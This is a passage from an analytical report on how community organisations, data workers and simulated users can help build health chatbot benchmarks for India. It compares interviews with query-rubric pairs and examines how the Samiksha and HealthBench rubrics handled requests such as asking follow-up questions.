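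| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice for 48 hours of bleeding | Advice for a woman aged 48 |

The coil and fish examples are the clearest failures. A woman in Mumbai has no use for the price in dollars, and a list of American fish does not help her at the market. The breastfeeding question is less simple because the user does not name a country, so a chatbot with users all over the world might reasonably compare several. But the location of Myna Bolo's users is known. Whether the rubric is fair therefore depends on who is asking, which the query does not include.

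The advice on depression is the weakest case against HealthBench. Dey and colleagues point out that Myna Bolo's designers chose not to let it suggest medication, and that women in India would need a prescription for the drugs in the rubric. But herbal tea and warm milk are a poor response to a woman who was crying every day. A local doctor might also have marked the answer down, though for different reasons.

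Dey and colleagues do not count how many of the 244 scores were low because of American assumptions, so their examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Two of the researchers work for the foundation that runs the chatbot, Myna Bolo. The queries were mostly in English, although the chatbot also works in Hindi, Marathi and a mixture of Hindi and English. The study is still useful for anyone planning to collect query–rubric pairs, because it shows that assumptions from one country entered HealthBench's rubrics even though its physicians had worked in 60 countries.

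The researchers recommend keeping HealthBench and adding dated checks for each region, so that a correct local answer earns its points. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts the benchmark to Japan, with at least seven physicians annotating and reviewing the material. CSOs could do similar work efficiently. They can easily write down the names of local fish and the price of a coil, so collecting these details in an interview would probably waste their time.

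### Writing scenarios

Some workshops fall between the two methods. The Mozilla Foundation describes one with Kwanele South Africa, which was building a chatbot, Zuzi, to give legal and social help to survivors of gender-based violence. Kwanele's staff led small groups in two online sessions of two hours each.

In the first session, participants worked with five scenarios about a fictional person, K, who wanted to know her rights and find support. They imagined what K would ask, what a chatbot might reply and which reply would help her most. Then the organisers added an unexpected event to each scenario, and the groups discussed what could go wrong and what should have happened. In the second session, participants invented their own characters, tried their scenarios on Zuzi and discussed how to prevent the problems they found.

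Participants produced something close to queries and described good answers, but they did not have to write criteria or assign points. The organisers used the discussions to draw up objectives for Kwanele's technical team to monitor. One concern was that Zuzi's answers changed when users rephrased a question. Another was that a lost internet connection might force a survivor to tell her story again, which could be traumatic. A query–rubric pair for a single message would not have revealed either problem, since both appear only when somebody uses the chatbot more than once.

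Four hours is longer than a single interview takes, but far shorter than a large set of query–rubric pairs would need. The fictional character also lets people discuss violence without describing their own experience. However, the team still has to interpret a good deal. "The chatbot should give users a sense of agency" is an objective, and someone has to decide what a rater should look for in an answer.

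### How Samiksha changed its plan

Samiksha's pilot team originally wanted CSOs to supply finished pairs, but it obtained only a few. It is unclear what kind of pairs the team had in mind. In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Hamna and colleagues say they intended to collect query–rubric pairs, whereas in the version for the CHI 2026 conference they refer to prompt–response pairs. These are quite different tasks for a CSO, because writing a rubric means setting rules for judging any answer rather than giving one example of an answer.

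The approach changed because the five CSOs were willing to help but had little capacity to write pairs or to apply a detailed rubric to chatbot answers. They took part without pay and could manage a few sessions of about an hour each, spread over the project.

At the clinicians' pace of 17.7 minutes per rubric, one person could write about three rubrics in an hour. Writing rubrics for the pilot's 810 queries would have taken 239 hours, or 48 hours for each of the five CSOs. The expansion's 23,785 queries would have taken about 7,000 hours. These rough estimates cover only the rubrics and assume that somebody else writes the queries. A smaller benchmark would have been possible, but a few hour-long sessions could not have produced a separate rubric for every query.

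The team therefore held open interviews, using a guide with 20 prompts in six parts. The interviewers first asked about the organisation's work and the people it serves, then about its experience with apps, other digital tools and any chatbot it ran or planned. They next asked what questions people have about their health, whom they usually turn to, and whether relying on AI or the internet had led to false or harmful information. The fifth part covered good and bad answers. At the end, the interviewers asked whether the CSO would comment on the benchmark's queries and share examples of its own.

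In the fifth part, the researchers showed the interviewee a few hypothetical queries and asked for "green flags and red flags" in the answers a chatbot might give. For the woman with the iron tablets, a green flag might be advice to take them after a meal, and a red flag might be telling her she can stop taking them. This comes close to a spoken query–rubric pair, because the CSO provides criteria for a particular question, but without having to word them carefully or assign them points. However, the team chooses the questions, so the exercise doesn't uncover problems the team hasn't thought of.

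Only three of the 20 prompts are directly about what makes an answer good or bad. If an interviewer gave every prompt equal time, these three would take up nine minutes of an hour. Interviewers could spend longer on interesting answers, and a story about a failed chatbot may contain advice about good answers. Even so, the guide is better for finding out what people ask than for working out how to score the replies.

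Two researchers conducted each interview, mostly in English, with some Hindi or Malayalam. The interviews were not recorded, so the team could not check any translation by the note-taker when coding the notes later. But staff may have talked more freely about their own chatbots' failures without a recording.

Hamna and colleagues' claim to have reached saturation is hard to accept on the evidence they give. The team interviewed all five organisations it had shortlisted, but did not interview a sixth to check whether new subjects would still come up. The researchers also refined the questions after each interview, so if an issue first appeared in the fourth, the earlier organisations might have had something to say about it but were never asked. Five interviews could be enough for a broad list of health topics, and the team added an "everything else" category for what the list missed, but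 they are much less likely to be enough for the details of good advice on eight different areas of health.

### Comparing the methods

Samiksha's pilot shows that five busy organisations preferred talking to writing, but not that talking produced better criteria. The researchers changed methods without running a controlled comparison, such as asking similar CSOs to use different methods or building a benchmark with each method. The CSOs might have written more pairs with payment, a simpler form or more time.

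A benchmark team could compare the two methods experimentally by randomly assigning some CSOs to write query–rubric pairs and others to give open interviews. Researchers have compared interview methods this way before. In the 1980s, engineers who wanted to build "expert systems", programs that reproduced a specialist's reasoning, first had to get specialists to explain how they reasoned. In *Knowledge Acquisition Using Structured Interviewing*, Agarwal and Tanniru (1990) reported an experiment comparing unstructured interviews with interviews organised around a model of a business decision.

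The psychologist Robert Hoffman compared several methods of eliciting experts' knowledge in his 1987 article "The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology". He counted how many new and relevant statements each method produced per minute of work, including the time for preparation and analysis. Unstructured interviews did poorly. Experts produced more per minute when they commented on a prepared list of statements, or when they worked on a familiar problem with limited time or information.

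Hoffman's result suggests that an hour of free conversation may not be an efficient use of a CSO's time. But he weighted every new statement equally, and the remark about the strip under the mattress might change a benchmark more than 20 facts about iron. Preparing a list also requires the interviewer to know a fair amount already, and a team new to maternal health might prepare the wrong one.

Other advice from the period helps reconcile the two approaches. *Interviewing for Knowledge* recommends structured interviews to obtain complete and reliable knowledge, and tells interviewers to move from general questions to specific ones. Wood and Ford (1993) begin with open description to learn the expert's own terms, then use more structured questions to explore how the ideas are related. They also want interviewers to separate gathering knowledge from building the system. An interviewer already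 thinking about a four-part rubric may hear only the remarks that fit one of its parts.

The strongest argument for interviews is that they reduce the burden on CSOs, although much of the work passes to the researchers. A team that saves a CSO 48 hours of writing has to analyse the interview notes itself, and it is less qualified than the CSO to decide what a good answer contains.

Interviews also tend to cover a wider range of problems. In an hour, a CSO can mention a dozen subjects and explain why people avoid asking about some of them, while a writer might finish three rubrics. Query–rubric pairs go into more detail on the subjects they cover. For instance, with a criterion about the risk of stopping iron tablets, a rater with no medical training would notice when an answer omits that risk.

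Pairs make it easier to compare what organisations think. If two charities write criteria for the same query, the team might see that one gives eight points to a referral and the other gives two. After open interviews with changing questions, the team cannot tell whether a charity that never mentioned referrals disagrees with making them or wasn't asked. But separate authors may apply different standards to different queries. *LexRubric*'s experts dealt with this by first agreeing on general standards, such as what an answer should do when the user leaves out important legal facts. HealthBench has 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to more than one conversation.

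People can judge the same answer differently even when they share a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines how physicians decided whether answers met these consensus criteria. Differences between individual physicians and between criteria left about 82 percent of the variation in their yes-or-no judgements unexplained. Most cases had only two physicians, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to suggest whose judgement was unusual.

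Pairs also make it simpler to trace a score back to its source. If a model loses six points for telling a woman to ignore her mother-in-law, the team can find the person who wrote that criterion and ask her about it. She may not have written down her reasons, though. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its criteria were written and weighted without a transparent explanation of why one point mattered more than another. *GAPS* promotes a rival method that generates rubrics from medical guidelines, but the criticism is fair. Adding a box to the form for the writer's reason would easily address it.

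Interview notes, by contrast, often include the reason for a criterion, because people explain themselves when they talk. But a researcher has to interpret their remarks to write the criterion. To keep the criteria tied to what the CSO said, the team can record interviews with the CSO's consent, note which remarks support each criterion, and send the draft back for correction. Correcting the draft would take the CSO minutes rather than days.

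Researchers have considerable freedom under either method. After interviews, they decide which remarks matter and how to interpret them. With query–rubric pairs, they make many of the important choices beforehand, when they select the writers, design the form and set the range of points. They may also discard finished work, as OpenAI did with questions its models could answer. A CSO whose words appear in a published rubric may have had no say in which of its queries the team kept.

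### Criteria that change once people see answers

In both methods, people usually describe a good answer before they have read any. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found a problem with this while developing EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automated checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the user to grade a sample of outputs, and chooses the checks that best match those grades.

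The researchers noticed what they call "criteria drift". People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen. Someone at the maternity charity might not think to penalise an answer for recommending an expensive brand of iron tablet until a chatbot recommended one.

*iRULER* (2026) reports similar behaviour among people who wrote rubrics for essays and alternated between editing the rubric and revising the writing. One participant realised that two of his criteria might overlap. The process was also tiring. Another participant, judging the rubric and the essay at once, said it "felt like my brain was splitting in two."

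This is a problem for pairs that a CSO writes from scratch, and for Samiksha's exercise with green and red flags, which asked about answers a chatbot might give. It was probably less serious in the pilot than it would have been elsewhere, because most of the CSOs already ran chatbots. Participants in Kwanele's second workshop could react to what Zuzi wrote, and CSO experts in Samiksha's later workshops could also react to real answers.

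A team with only two hours of a CSO's time could use the first for an open interview and then draft a few query–rubric pairs from it. In the second hour, it could show the CSO's staff several models' answers and the draft criteria, and ask what the criteria had missed. Staff would then be correcting a draft instead of writing one from scratch. They might accept a poor draft out of politeness, so the interviewer should ask for their opinion of the answers before showing them the rubric.

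If the criteria change, the team has to rescore the earlier answers, or it will be comparing models under different rules. It should also keep sensible criteria that every current model meets. If no chatbot today tells a pregnant woman to stop taking her iron tablets, nobody who reads today's answers will think of that mistake, but a later model could make it.

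## Where the users' questions come from

Interviews with CSOs give a benchmark team subjects and opinions, but few test questions. Samiksha's pilot team therefore asked its 15 data workers, all native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, to write questions they would really want answered.

### From interview notes to topics

Hamna and colleagues turned their interview notes into topics by thematic coding, which means labelling passages by subject and grouping the labels that recur. This produced 15 topics, which the researchers merged into eight broader themes:

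- getting primary health care, including costs and insurance
- injuries and infectious diseases
- chronic conditions
- wellness habits, such as diet, sleep and exercise
- reproductive health
- maternal health
- children's health
- care of older people

A ninth category took everything else.

The merged themes are easy to give to a writer, but they lose detail. For example, the CSOs had described their work on high-risk pregnancy, but a worker who sees only the words "maternal health" may write about diet instead. The researchers therefore put together a few example queries for each theme, in Indian English, from what the CSOs had told them, and gave these to the workers. The examples include the question about fasting for Shivratri and the one about the gynaecologist who tells a patient's mother everything.

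### Written queries and translated ones

Each worker wrote about 50 queries in their own language, spread evenly over the nine categories. This produced 270 queries per language, or 810 in all. The team asked for realistic queries with relevant context and no personal information, and let workers skip a topic.

One Malayalam query comes from a woman who gave birth by caesarean six years ago. Everyone now says it is time for another child, and she asks about the risks because "I wish to have a normal delivery this time." A researcher working from a medical textbook could have written the medical part of her question, but would probably have left out what her relatives were saying. A Kannada speaker with dengue has heard that papaya leaves help and asks if this is true. Another has diabetes, doesn't feel like taking tablets and asks, "How can I keep diabetes in check without it?"

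The instructions told workers to imagine putting their questions to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. A worker who followed this closely would leave out questions that people find easier to ask a chatbot. The workers also knew that Karya, the company that recruited them, would review everything they wrote.

For a separate task, the team selected 260 English queries from chatbot logs that CSOs had shared, after removing duplicates, unintelligible messages and personal details. Workers translated each query into all three languages and added local detail where it helped. The 780 "localised" queries therefore contain only 260 different questions.

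### What went wrong in the pilot

The examples influenced what workers wrote. After reading one about snakebite, they wrote several queries about rat bites. The team also suspects that an example about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit led to a query about papaya leaves. This makes it hard to tell whether workers asked about rat bites because they are a common worry or because of the researchers' snakebite example.

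The written queries also leaned towards general information and away from urgent problems. This is unsurprising, since someone sitting at a desk writing six questions about injuries doesn't need urgent help. But a benchmark made of such questions could show that a chatbot gives good advice about exercise, but not whether it sends people to hospital in time.

Giving every topic the same number of queries can also misrepresent how often real users get a good answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of wellness queries well but only 60 percent of maternal ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 75 percent. If real users ask three maternal questions for every wellness question, they get a good answer only 67.5 percent of the time. Hamna and colleagues suggest that CSOs could help by describing how often each kind of question comes up.

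The team left all 780 translated log queries out of both the human and the automated evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone. For example, "Tell me about implants" could refer to contraceptive or dental implants. Another user asked how to take "the shadow pill", which is probably Chhaya, a contraceptive whose name means "shadow" in Hindi. A translator who didn't know the brand could easily turn the question into nonsense.

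As a result, paid writers composed every query that counted towards the pilot's scores, which used none of the questions people had actually sent to a chatbot. The decision is understandable in a test where the chatbot gets one message and gives one answer. But by dropping the vague queries and telling writers to include context, the team removed many of the cases that would show whether a chatbot follows the CSOs' recommendation to ask for missing details.

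### The validation rules added in 2026

For the expansion to 11 languages, Bhat and colleagues changed the training and added a separate check. Workers first learned how chatbots differ from search engines and what mistakes chatbots make. The trainers then asked for questions a person would naturally put to an expert *or a chatbot*, and encouraged workers to write about what made them curious.

Language experts then checked that each query was understandable, on topic and free of identifying information, and that it included relevant details. They rejected queries that were too generic, named the topic, sounded like a textbook or exam, or drew directly on one of the examples. They also expected each worker's queries to differ from one another.

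The rule about examples only partly solves the snakebite problem, because a question about rat bites is not a copy of the example. None of the rules deals with urgency. They would also probably reject some questions that real people sent. Among the pilot's log queries, "Can I drink coffee during TB treatment?" would pass, but "Tell me about implants" would probably fail for lack of detail.

The experts also had to use judgement, and some of the published queries look borderline. One Marathi speaker asks how to decide between computing, which they prefer, and becoming a doctor, which their family wants. That sounds like a real dilemma. The Gujarati query "How far has India progressed in foreign investment today?" could have come from an exam paper. A checker cannot tell from how a question sounds whether the writer wanted the answer.

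### Are data workers "representative end users"?

Hamna and colleagues describe the pilot's data workers as "representative end users" because they all regularly used chatbots for personal and professional purposes. They were certainly users, and when a woman writes a question she herself would ask, it is first-hand evidence about her, unlike a CSO's guess.

It is unclear whether the 15 workers represented other users. They were aged 19 to 36, and 11 were women. Ten had an undergraduate education, four had a graduate education and one had a high-school education. The pilot's table of participants does not include their income or whether they lived in a village or a city.

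The group had nobody over 36, although one of the eight themes was care of older people. The theme's definition refers to "caring for older family members", so it covers carers' questions but has no obvious place for questions from older people themselves, such as a 70-year-old who wants to know whether her tablets are making her dizzy. The group also had nobody under 19 and nobody new to chatbots, and it is unlikely to have included anyone who would have to speak to a chatbot because they can't read or type. Some of these people belong to the low-income and rural groups that the project hoped to reach through CSOs.

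The claim is more plausible if "end users" means people who already use chatbots at work and at home, since they may well be younger and better educated than average. But the team gives no figures on Indian chatbot users to compare with its 15 workers, and the benchmark is supposed to reflect the needs of whole communities.

The small number of writers matters too, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other and each writer wrote, on average, a fifth of the queries in their language. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of queries by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per writer (here 54) and *ρ* measures how similar one writer's queries are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* were only 0.1, the 810 queries would give the team about as much information about the average user as 129 queries by 129 different people. Asking the same 15 workers for more queries would hardly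 improve this, and the missing groups would still be missing.

The expansion may have reached a wider range of people. Its training began by introducing workers to chatbots, which suggests that some had little experience with them.

### Other ways to hear from users

A benchmark team could get users' questions from several other sources, each with its own blind spot.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
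|---|---|---|
| Data workers | What particular people think of asking about a set topic | How often people ask it, or what they ask in an emergency |
| Chatbot logs, with consent | What users typed, in what order and how often | Questions from people who never use that chatbot or who refuse consent |
| Panels of service users | Why a question matters and what people did with the answer | What people ask only in private, or what those who avoid the service would ask |
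| Deliberative groups | What people think a chatbot should do after discussing it | What they would have typed before the discussion |
| Simulated users | How a chatbot copes when one feature of the user changes | What any real group of people asks or wants |

Logs are the best evidence of how people write to a chatbot, but the chatbot's answers also affect what people ask. If it answers questions about miscarriage badly, users may stop asking them. Consent can also distort logs, since people with the most sensitive questions may be the least willing to share them. For future rounds, Hamna and colleagues plan to use logged queries as starting points to which data workers can add context. The added context would make the queries usable in a single-message test, but it would also supply details that the real users left out. Keeping the earlier messages, where users have agreed to this, would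 preserve the meaning without rewriting the question.

A panel can collect questions that logs miss. A CSO could invite a dozen people over 60 and ask them to write down every health question they have over two weeks, with a relative or staff member writing for those who can't. The notes would be first-hand, and the team could ask what prompted each question. But members may not admit to some questions in front of the staff who treat them.

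Deliberative groups are better suited to deciding what makes a good answer than to collecting questions. An early example is STELA, which Bergman, Marchal and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They held focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States to develop rules for chatbot behaviour. Discussion lets people hear objections and change their minds, which helps when writing a rule but is less useful for finding out what someone would ask a chatbot in private.

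### Users simulated by language models

A language model can also play the user. Researchers do this mostly in tests that last several turns, where somebody has to reply to the chatbot and hiring people for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether simulated users follow their instructions. It used 375 tasks from τ-bench, a family of customer-service benchmarks in which an AI agent helps a customer of a phone company, airline, shop or bank. Another model plays the customer. It receives private instructions about who the customer is, what they know and what they want, and it should give out information only when the agent asks.

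Jain and Sandhu used the same agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. Across seven such models, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent, a difference of 15.2 percentage points.

They also scored the simulators. A language model wrote four to eight criteria for each task, a different model reviewed them, and the first model then graded the conversations. A simulator passed a conversation only if it met every criterion that applied. The best simulator passed 86 percent of its conversations and the worst passed 60 percent. This measure is strict, because a simulator with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of six independent criteria would pass only 74 percent of its conversations.

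The most common failure was giving information too early. One simulated phone customer opened the conversation with his name and number before the agent had asked for either. Such slips changed the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, so they were hard to detect from the final result. But they made the agent's job easier: in successful conversations where the customer disclosed too much, the agent made about one fewer lookup or other action. A health chatbot tested this way could seem competent without ever having to ask a patient for a missing detail.

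*UserProxyBench* measures whether a simulator follows its script, which Jain and Sandhu distinguish from realism. A simulator could pass every conversation and still not resemble any real customer. The grading also depends heavily on one language model, and only one person checked a sample of its grades.

Other studies from 2026 compared simulated users with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real chatbot conversations, some of them about health, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. These models also revealed more about their supposed relationships and plans, and praised the chatbot far more.

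Describing the user in more detail, for example as "a pregnant woman in rural Kerala", may not fix this. Liu and colleagues tried similar descriptions, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and all three models they tested this way became wordier. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of people using a conversational search system, found that prompts had little effect. Its simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers tried instructions to be terse and examples of real messages, but a program trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones could still do so easily. Changing the model's weights closed the gap, but a team would still need real users' messages to know that such a change had worked.

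Simulated users are also too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. On its 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the agent made a mistake, simulators tended to change course without complaint where people would object. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so a team cannot assume that the newest model will solve the problem. The human participants were also acting out written instructions, so people with a real problem might differ from the simulators even more.

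The comparison most relevant to Samiksha is *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which included participants from India. The researchers grouped 18 online-shopping tasks by difficulty and measured the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 percentage points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and 18.9 points both for Indians and for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English.

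All the participants were proficient in English, and the tasks involved orders and returns, so these figures don't measure how well a model would imitate a Kannada speaker with diabetes. But they suggest that simulators may be least accurate for some of the people community benchmarks are meant to include.

The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone in 62 percent of the human conversations but only 40 percent of the simulated ones. Real people misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. A chatbot for the public has to cope with these mistakes, and a test with simulated users would include fewer of them.

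Simulators may be even worse at predicting what people do with an answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, asked language models whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look the matter up. The most accurate model in their main comparison differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. The models were fairly small by current standards, so stronger ones might come closer.

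Simulated users can still help a team find faults in its software before it pays people to take part, and they could also continue a conversation that a real person began. If a chatbot responds to "Tell me about implants" by asking which kind, a simulator can answer "contraceptive". The team would then have to check that the answer did not also reveal the woman's age, medical history and plans for a family. But a team cannot use a simulator to find out that people ask about implants in the first place.

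### Recording whose questions a benchmark holds

Whichever source a team chooses, readers need to know whose questions the benchmark contains. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes "source users", who produced a benchmark's content, from "target users", whose needs its scores are meant to reflect. In Samiksha's pilot, the source users were 15 young adults, and the target users were the much larger communities that the CSOs serve.

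Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. They scored each resource on six items, giving 0 if the documentation did not mention the item, 1 if it did, and 2 if it provided something readers could inspect, such as labels in the data. All 16 resources scored 2 for source users and 1 for target users or setting. Nine gave some information about the people who labelled or checked the data, but no records that readers could inspect.

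A resource could score 2 for source users just by identifying a platform such as Reddit, so readers may learn where the text came from but very little about the people who wrote it.

Samiksha's Bengali queries show why teams also need to document a benchmark's target users. People speak Bengali in both India and Bangladesh, and the queries often did not include the user's location. In response to a query about paying an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment services from Bangladesh. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the models had no information about location. A label giving the intended user's country would at least show readers which answer the team was looking for, and the team could decide whether to give the chatbot the label too.

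Nayeem and Rafiei offer a checklist that covers source users, target users, the people who label the data, local conventions, the treatment of equally valid answers, and geographic information. A benchmark built with CSOs could also keep a record for each query. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Written by a data worker |
| Writer | Kannada speaker, aged 25 to 36 |
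| Person with the problem | The writer's father, aged 68 |
| Intended user | Adult caring for a parent in rural Karnataka |
| Examples the writer had seen | Snakebite; tuberculosis at home |
| Changes | Validator removed the name of a hospital |

With these records, a reader could count how many queries about older people came from older people, or leave out all those written after the snakebite example. But detailed labels can expose the writers. Only one of the pilot's 15 workers had stopped at high school, so labelling each query with its writer's education would link everything that person wrote, including any questions about sex or contraception. With a group this small, the team would do better to publish only the number of workers at each education level and keep the full records private.

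## Turning interview notes into a scoring rubric

A benchmark needs both queries and rules for judging the answers, and Samiksha's team wanted its rules to come from the CSOs. The researchers' interview notes contained remarks such as "the chatbot should ask back". Raters cannot score answers directly against such notes, so the researchers had to decide what each remark meant, whether to keep it and how to word it.

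### From a vague idea to a score

Social scientists face a similar task when they measure political ideology or job satisfaction. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described the stages that lead from an idea like these to a measurement. In 2025 Hanna Wallach and colleagues recommended the same stages to people who evaluate generative AI. Nari Johnson and colleagues follow them in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*:

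- The background concept is the vague idea people start with, such as "cultural sensitivity".
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition of what the team wants to measure.
- The measurement instrument is the means of scoring, including the questions, the instructions and the person or program that applies them.
- The measurements are the scores themselves.

Deciding what a concept means is a separate task from deciding how to measure it. Wallach and colleagues, as summarised by Johnson and colleagues, argue that people who know the subject can do the first without understanding the second. A CSO worker who has counselled young women for ten years can say whether an answer that sides with the parents counts as respectful, even if she doesn't know how to write instructions for a model judge. In most AI evaluations, people like her join only at the end, when they rate outputs using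 somebody else's definition.

This example of the stages starts with a real remark from the Samiksha pilot, but the steps after it are invented. A CSO representative described a woman whose family opposes her taking a training course. The representative said a chatbot should acknowledge her family situation, not tell her, "It's your individual freedom, just avoid your family."

The team starts by asking the CSO what it means. Should the chatbot advise the woman to obey? What if her family threatens her? The CSO might reply that the course matters, but that she has to go on living with these people, and that her safety comes first if there is any violence. Together they write a definition:

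> An answer respects family circumstances if it treats the family's objection as something the user has to deal with, suggests a step she can take without breaking with them, and leaves the decision to her. If she mentions threats or violence, her safety comes first.

The CSO can check every word of this. The researchers then turn it into three yes-or-no questions for raters, with a separate list for queries that mention violence. The table shows the three questions applied to some possible answers.

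| Answer | Deals with the objection | Suggests a step without a break | Leaves the decision to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an adult. Ignore them and enrol." | No | No | No |
| "Your parents know best. Talk to them and accept what they decide." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Could your mother visit the training centre with you? Whatever she thinks, the choice is yours." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the last question, the advice to accept whatever her parents decide would score as well as the best answer. A rater given only the phrase "cultural awareness" might even prefer it. Writing the definition down also helps when a score looks wrong, because the team can check whether the problem is in the definition, the questions or the rater's judgment.

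A CSO can't settle the definition alone. Adcock and Collier expected researchers to revise a concept they couldn't measure reliably, so someone with technical knowledge has to tell the CSO when this happens.

### What happened to the CSOs' requests in the pilot

Hamna and colleagues used a shorter process, condensing what all five CSOs had said about good and bad answers into four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply. They do not publish which request led to which criterion, so the last column below is based on comparing their summary of the interviews with the wording that raters received.

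| What CSOs asked for | Nearest criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing details before advising | None | Vanished |
| Use plain, relatable language | Clarity and fluency | Survived |
| Inform people without overloading them | Completeness and conciseness | Survived |
| Reassure without prescribing | None | Vanished |
| Avoid diagnosing too early | Accuracy | Blurred |
| Respect family and social circumstances | Helpfulness and relevance | Blurred |
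| Send people to nearby care when appropriate | Helpfulness and relevance | Blurred |

The rubric captured the request for plain language well, because raters judged whether the answer was easy to understand. Several CSOs also wanted chatbots to cope with dialects, but raters judged whether the answer was grammatically correct, and a strict rater might mark down a reply in the user's own dialect as bad grammar.

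The rubric also included the request about overload, but raters gave one mark for completeness and conciseness together. This made the scores hard to interpret, because "Somewhat" could mean that an answer was too long or too short.

The rubric didn't capture a CSO's warning about diagnosis. The CSO had objected to chatbots "immediately diagnosing diseases like blood cancer or PCOD" (polycystic ovarian disease, a hormonal condition). Raters judged whether the information seemed trustworthy and factually correct. Suppose a woman writes that her periods are irregular, and the chatbot replies that she has PCOD. A rater without medical training might find the diagnosis convincing, and it might even turn out to be right, but the CSO's objection would still apply because the chatbot had no grounds for the diagnosis yet.

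The helpfulness criterion didn't tell raters to consider family circumstances either. "Just avoid your family" directly addresses the woman's question, which is part of what raters looked for under helpfulness. Some raters would share the CSO's concern and mark the answer down anyway.

None of the four criteria covers tone, so a curt reply that told someone which tablets to take could get a Yes on every one. Raters also compared answers in pairs and chose the one they preferred, with no guidelines about what made an answer good. A reassuring manner could have influenced those choices, but the team would have to listen to the raters' spoken explanations to find out.

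The most serious omission seems to be the request that chatbots ask follow-up questions, because the CSOs wanted chatbots to do this before anything else. If the person with low blood pressure wants to fast for Shivratri, a chatbot that followed the CSOs' advice would ask about their medicines and whether the fast allows water. A rater would probably answer No for both helpfulness and completeness because that reply contains no advice yet, and would give a better rating to a chatbot that guessed the missing details.

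Hamna and colleagues explain that they chose the criteria with single-message tests in mind. Such a test can show whether a chatbot's reply contains a sensible question, but not whether the chatbot makes good use of what the user says next. The pilot could therefore have included a criterion such as "asks about a missing fact that would change the advice", and accepted replies that gave safe general advice and then asked for the missing fact.

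### The criteria in 2026

For the expansion to four subjects, Bhat and colleagues revised the rubric. The table gives their reasons.

| Pilot | Expansion | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and relevance; completeness and conciseness | Content quality: raters tick any of four problems, or none | Raters mostly gave top marks, and the team could not tell why they gave lower ones |
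| Clarity and fluency | Language quality: raters tick spelling or grammar mistakes, bad word choice, poor flow, unclear meaning, or none | To identify particular faults in the language |
| Accuracy | Trustworthiness: raters would trust the answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to check it | Non-experts found factual correctness hard to judge |
| Relevance, as part of helpfulness | Local and cultural knowledge: the answer shows complete, partial or no understanding of the rater's local context | To find out whether an answer suits the place and culture |
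| A spoken explanation for every mark | A spoken explanation for local and cultural knowledge only | Raters found the explanations difficult and slow |

Most of these changes make rating easier. The lists of problems are a clear improvement because a rater can now say that an answer is too long without also suggesting that it might be too short. The question about local knowledge also lets raters say that people in their area wouldn't ask a given query at all, which helps the team check its queries.

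Replacing accuracy with trustworthiness goes further, because it changes what the team measures from a property of the answer to a judgment that depends on the reader. A reader who believes a confident but false diagnosis will say they trust it completely, and one who sensibly checks all medical advice will choose the middle option even when the answer is perfect. Still, the trust question seems to capture something besides good writing. Among answers that raters scored highly for language and content, those about law got the lowest trust scores.

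The rubric's question about local knowledge comes closest to the CSOs' request about families, but raters could easily read it more narrowly. In Bhat and colleagues' examples, poor local knowledge usually means missing facts about India. One answer about farm insurance, for instance, left out government schemes and who could use them. A rater who thinks of local context as laws, prices and schemes may not consider whether the advice would cause an argument at home.

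The 2026 rubric still has no item for reassurance, avoiding prescriptions or asking a question in return. A reply that only asks a question would deserve two ticks on the list of content problems, one for not fully answering the original question and one for missing important details, and two ticks are enough for the lowest content score. The instructions to the models also discourage such replies by telling each model to "answer" the question in no more than 400 words.

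Yet Bhat and colleagues think that asking a follow-up question is sometimes the better response. A Kannada speaker wanted to know what services the primary health centre in their village provides and whether it performs surgery. The model had no information about which village this was. It gave general information about such centres, worded as if by a resident ("At our village Primary Health Center"). Bhat and colleagues say that asking would have been a stronger reply, and they plan separate tests for queries that depend on location. Until those tests exist, a chatbot could lose points on their benchmark for asking a follow-up question.

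### Experts judge real answers

Bhat and colleagues held workshops on health, education and finance where CSOs could react to model outputs. Six organisations took part, only some of which had been in the earlier interviews. The 11 experts met online in groups of two or three, which implies at least four sessions. They spoke mostly English, switching to Hindi or Marathi when they preferred.

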